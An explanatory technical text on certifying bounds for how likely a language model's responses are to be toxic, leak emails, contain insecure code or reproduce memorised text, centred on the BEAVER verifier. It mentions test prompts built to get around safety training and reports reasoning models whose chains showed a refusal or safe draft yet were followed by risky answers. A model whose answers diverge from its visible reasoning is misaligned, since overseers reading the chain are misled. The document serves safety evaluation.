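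The same average can still certify a weak lower bound on the true probability. It is never negative and its expectation is at most the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of experiments. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. An upper bound requires additional information, such as a proven limit on the ratio P(y)/Q(y).

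An estimate is often more useful than a certificate when a decision depends on the order of magnitude, such as whether to add a filter or which of two versions to release. If a service sends ten million responses a day, a test of 1,000 responses that finds no harmful ones certifies a rate of at most 0.003, which allows up to 30,000 harmful responses a day. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about ten a day, and even if it is too low by a factor of eleven, as in the example, the true figure is about 110. A certificate is better when a developer has to prove a limit to a customer or regulator, who cannot easily check whether the unsafe model used for the estimate missed some kind of harmful response.

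## Bounding the probability that a language model's response has a property

Sampling uses only a language model's finished responses and ignores the next-token probabilities that the model computes in each run of the network (a forward pass). A tester with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a partial response to get the probability that the model's response begins that way. If a partial response has probability 0.2, the complete responses that start with it have a total probability of 0.2, provided that generation always ends. If the partial response already contains an insult, all of those complete responses do too, so the probability of an insult is at least 0.2. Bounds built up in this way are deterministic.

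A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so a verifier can run the unmodified network on one partial response at a time, without tracking boxes or segments through its layers. GenProve has to track such sets of neuron values because a latent path contains infinitely many codes. As with sampling, having more parameters only makes each run slower.

A partial response is like a lifted box with a weight, in that we know its total probability but not how that probability divides between good and bad outcomes. This comparison is ours, and the proofs below do not depend on it. Unlike a lifted box, a partial response can be split later without losing precision, because one more forward pass gives the exact probability of each next token.

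### The generation tree

All possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished response. There are far too many leaves to check them all, but most of the probability often lies on a few branches.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use this concentration to build a small tree. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. All other tokens go into a single end state that the tool does not explore. A standard program for analysing random processes then computes the probability of reaching a text with some property, such as a given bias score.

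The result is exact for the small tree, which is all Gross and colleagues claim. With α = 0.9 and ten tokens, the unexplored end states can hold up to 65% of the probability, or more if the limit k takes effect. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the full model never produces such a text. Adding the probability of the unexplored end states to the result would give an upper bound for the full model.

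### How BEAVER works

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that tracks the unexplored probability throughout. It stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie, a data structure in which responses with the same beginning share a path. The frontier is the set of unresolved leaves, which are either partial responses or complete responses that the property detector has not yet checked.

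At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable leaf from the frontier. If the leaf is an incomplete response, BEAVER runs the model once and adds a new leaf for each possible next token. If it is a complete response, the detector checks whether it has the property. BEAVER then computes the bounds as for boxes: l is the total probability of the responses found to satisfy the property, and u is 1 minus the total probability of those found to violate it. The bounds are valid after every step because each complete response either has been checked or begins with exactly one of the unresolved leaves.

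Suppose the property is "contains no insult", and let A to F stand for tokens. The model can also stop at any point.

| Step | Leaf | Probability | What happens | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, unfinished | 1.00 | the model gives A 0.60, B 0.25, stop 0.10, C 0.05 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | A, unfinished | 0.60 | the model gives stop 0.42, and D, E and F 0.06 each | [0, 1] |
| 3 | A, finished | 0.42 | satisfies the property | [0.42, 1] |
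| 4 | B, unfinished | 0.25 | the model gives stop 0.20, D 0.05 | [0.42, 1] |
| 5 | B, finished | 0.20 | violates the property | [0.42, 0.80] |
| 6 | empty, finished | 0.10 | satisfies the property | [0.52, 0.80] |

The probabilities in the fourth column include those of the earlier tokens, so "stop 0.42" is the probability of answering A and nothing else. After three forward passes, the satisfying responses have a total probability of 0.52 and the violating one has 0.20. The remaining 0.28 is unresolved mass, spread over five partial responses.

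BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. With ε = 0.06, it would stop after step 6. Like the undecided boxes of the hull method, many small leaves can still add up to wide bounds. For example, a thousand unresolved leaves with probability 0.0005 each would put the bounds 0.5 apart.

The user sets a risk threshold τ to classify each prompt from its bounds. A prompt is risky if u is below τ, safe if l is at least τ, and open otherwise. A prompt with bounds [0.52, 0.80] is risky at τ = 0.9, open at τ = 0.7 and safe at τ = 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues use 0.9, so a "safe" prompt may still lead to a violation in up to 10% of responses.

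Two shortcuts save time without making the bounds invalid. BEAVER can drop very unlikely tokens, as long as it adds their probability to u. If later text cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can also reject a partial response as soon as the violation appears. In a small example from the paper, where a model answers with shell commands and some commands are forbidden, early rejection avoids three of eight forward passes. It also lowers u from 0.91 to 0.83, which changes the verdict from open to risky.

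### In what sense the search is optimal

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER reaches any given tolerance ε in the fewest forward passes of any verifier that starts from an empty trie and extends one partial response per pass. To reach ε, every such verifier must extend all partial responses with probability above ε. BEAVER extends only those, because extending a response never makes it more probable.

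The theorem does not guarantee the narrowest bounds for a given number of passes. Suppose the frontier holds a partial response of probability 0.3 that can continue in thousands of ways, and another of probability 0.2 that is certain to end at the next token. BEAVER uses its next pass to extend the first, which barely narrows the bounds, whereas extending the second would narrow them by 0.2.

Two other selection rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes as BEAVER's to reach the same tolerance. But on the insecure code task below, they certified more prompts as safe. For Qwen3-4B, one of them certified 73 prompts, compared with BEAVER's 54, and used 30% more passes.

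### What BEAVER certified

The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks has 300 prompts, and each prompt combines a request from a safety benchmark with a system prompt written to get around the model's safety training.

- In the privacy task, the model continues a list of names and email addresses. A response violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
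- In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure. A rule-based detector looks for insecure patterns in up to 32 tokens.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence. A response of up to 32 tokens violates the property if a classifier gives any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

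| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all five models, BEAVER left 46% of the secure-code prompts undecided, compared with 21% for toxicity and 6% for privacy. It certified 43% of the privacy prompts safe, but only about one in seven on each of the other tasks. A model's ranking depends on the task. Qwen3-4B has by far the fewest risky toxicity prompts, but about as many risky secure-code prompts as most of the other models.

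Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling verifier that draws complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier used 13 times as many passes.

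Toxic answers can take thousands of forms, and the sampling verifier has to draw each one separately. BEAVER can reject a toxic beginning and all its possible continuations at once, which probably explains much of its lead on this task.

Ordinary statistical sampling would do much better than this baseline. Suppose 30% of the responses to a prompt are non-toxic, close to the average upper bound of 0.317 that BEAVER found for Gemma-3-12B. Then at least four of ten random responses will be toxic with probability 99%. If at least 90% of responses were non-toxic, that probability would be at most 1.3%. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average for this model. The factor of 7.6 therefore applies to sampling that must also give a deterministic proof. A tester who accepts a few wrong verdicts among hundreds of prompts can reach a verdict on many of those prompts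 with less computation than BEAVER.

### Why length matters

Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step. The most likely response then has probability 0.19 if it is 16 tokens long, 0.03 at 32 tokens, and less than 0.001 at 66 tokens. If all responses were 66 tokens long, BEAVER with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop before checking any complete response, so l would stay at 0 and only early rejection could lower u.

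The number of passes also depends on how varied the possible responses are. BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 passes per privacy prompt, because the model has few choices when writing an email address. Secure-code prompts took about 1,140 on average, and many were still unresolved.

A smaller tolerance helps, but it needs much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, Wadhwa and colleagues found the following.

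| Tolerance | Open prompts, of 300 | Mean width | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |

Most of the prompts settled by the smaller tolerances turned out to be safe.

BEAVER treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a "safe" verdict covers only the first 16 or 32 tokens and does not rule out an insult after that. A "risky" verdict still holds for longer responses if later text cannot undo a violation, because allowing more tokens then cannot make violations less common.

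### Distributions of prompts and chains of reasoning

Wadhwa and colleagues estimate how common risky prompts are by treating each task's 300 prompts as a random sample and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER classifies as risky. The resulting claim about the whole prompt distribution is statistical, even though BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is deterministic.

On privacy, the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 42% for every model, which means that each model outputs a listed address with probability above 10% in at least 42% of these adversarial contexts. The lower ends are at least 27% for secure code and 14% for toxicity. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so a privacy bound that holds for all five models at once has to use the 99% intervals, which give about 41% with at least 95% confidence.

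The privacy distribution combines 50 requests with variations on a single adversarial text, so the 42% figure does not apply to jailbreaks in general. Any listed address counts as a violation, even if it does not belong to the person named in the request.

BEAVER counts open prompts as not risky, so the upper end of each interval bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER classifies as risky. For Qwen2.5-14B on privacy, BEAVER found 162 risky prompts and left 52 open, so up to 214 of the 300 may be risky.

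BEAVER can also test whether a reasoning model's answer follows from the chain of reasoning the model writes first. People often read this chain to judge whether the model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, then kept each chain fixed and computed bounds for the answers that could follow it.

| Model | Task | Chains that looked safe | Followed by an answer certified risky |
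|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

A toxicity chain counted as looking safe if it contained a decision to refuse, and a secure-code chain did if the code drafted in it passed the detector. In the secure-code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, and the model then added that line in its answer. The secure-code results therefore do not show that the models switched from a secure approach to an insecure one, but someone reading only the chain would still have missed the problem.

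Safety can be hard to prove. In the same test, BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of the 301 Qwen3 chains containing a decision to refuse. A refusal can take many forms, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stays unresolved.

### Searching only for violations

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same tree but look only for harmful responses. Their program uses the model's internal values to guess which branches are likely to become harmful and explores those first. Whenever the detector finds a harmful partial response, the program adds that response's probability to a running total.

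This total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the guesses are poor. The harmful branches found so far do not overlap, and their probabilities are known exactly, so the sum of those probabilities cannot exceed the total for all harmful responses. As with early rejection in BEAVER, the argument assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows it.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B sampled each token from the ten most likely at temperature 1.0. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful responses and gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of [0, 0.052]. The search proved a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one harmful response in 2.4 million. Together, the lower bound from the search and the upper bound from sampling leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

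The lower bound can also be far too low, and sampling is much more informative when harmful responses are common. In two further tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, random samples did contain harmful responses. In one test, Clopper-Pearson gave an interval of [0.024, 0.207] for the same budget and similar settings, while the search proved a lower bound of only 4.18 × 10⁻⁹.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

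A lower bound on the probability of harm gives an upper bound u on the probability that a response is harmless, but leaves the lower bound l at 0. Wadhwa and colleagues object that such a method can certify that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe, however long it runs. If it finds no harmful responses, the model may be harmless or the search may have missed them.

They also implemented the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget for each prompt. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it certified 20 prompts as risky, and BEAVER certified 47. On secure code, the figures were 13 and 18. But at τ = 0.9, a risky verdict requires violations with a total probability above 10%, and the search was designed for much rarer ones.

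A lower bound alone can still disprove a claim of safety. If a developer claims that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt at most once in a billion times, a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ proves the claim false. If the model answered that prompt ten million times, it would give at least four harmful answers on average. The search also produces the harmful responses, which developers can use to retrain the model. BEAVER would usually leave such rare responses unresolved, because its tolerance in these experiments was 0.001 or 0.01.

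In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use one-sided bounds to study memorised text. They give a model 50 tokens from a document in its training data and ask how likely the model is to produce the next 50 almost word for word. They run beam search, which keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that differ from the original by at most five token edits.

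Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.143, and near-verbatim with probability at least 0.716. Finding this lower bound took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability near 0.001 by sampling can take about 100,000 samples.

Beam search works well here because memorised text is unusually predictable. A 50-token continuation with a probability above 0.001 has a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87 per token. Such a continuation nearly always follows the model's top choices, so it is likely to stay among the 20 that the program keeps. But a lower bound of zero does not prove that a passage is safe from copying, because the program may have dropped the relevant continuation early.

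One version of the program also computes an upper bound, by adding to the lower bound the probability of all dropped continuations that could still have ended up close to the original. Cooper and colleagues found this upper bound often too loose to be useful. It helps only if those dropped continuations have a small total probability.

### Which decoding settings a guarantee covers

The probability of a response depends on how the software picks each token. The temperature T makes the choice more or less predictable by raising every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

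| Source | Settings covered | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | the likely tokens selected by α and k | chosen by the user |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, main results | temperature 1, all tokens | up to 16 or 32 tokens |
| Nazeri and colleagues | temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, with top-10 or top-20 sampling, each separately | up to 128 tokens |
| Cooper and colleagues | top-40 sampling | 50 tokens |

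BEAVER's program drops unlikely tokens but adds their probability to u, so the main results cover all tokens. Top-k sampling instead shares that probability among the remaining tokens. If the remaining tokens have 95% of the probability at each of 32 steps, a response that uses only those tokens becomes about five times as likely. A lower bound for top-10 sampling may therefore be false for the full distribution.

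Top-k sampling can also reduce a probability to zero. In tests with Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages that the model could not reproduce exactly under top-40 sampling but could reproduce almost exactly with probability above 0.001. The near-exact copies often differed from the original only in spacing or punctuation.

Temperature can have a much larger effect. In the test on Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues' search proved a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0 but only 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹ at 0.2. The true probabilities may be higher, but lowering the temperature does make an unlikely sequence of tokens far less likely.

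Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their secure-code test of Qwen3-4B with several decoding settings. At temperature 1, BEAVER certified 53 prompts safe and left 144 unresolved. At temperature 0.7, with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, it certified 189 safe and left 9 unresolved. Greedy decoding left none unresolved because it produces only one response per prompt, so the probability of the property is either 0 or 1. Verifying a model under the settings used in deployment can therefore be both more relevant and easier.

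However, more predictable decoding can also make violations more likely. Suppose the most likely response to a prompt violates the property and has probability 0.4, while all other responses satisfy it. The probability of satisfying the property is then 0.6 at temperature 1 but 0 under greedy decoding. In the secure-code test, 85 of the 300 prompts were risky under greedy decoding.

All these methods need the model's next-token probabilities, so they suit open-weight models and developers who test their own systems. These probabilities can vary slightly between runs of the same model on the same software. Between two BEAVER runs with identical settings, the verdict changed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. The bounds are deterministic given the probabilities the verifier received, but a prompt close to the threshold may get a different verdict on another run.
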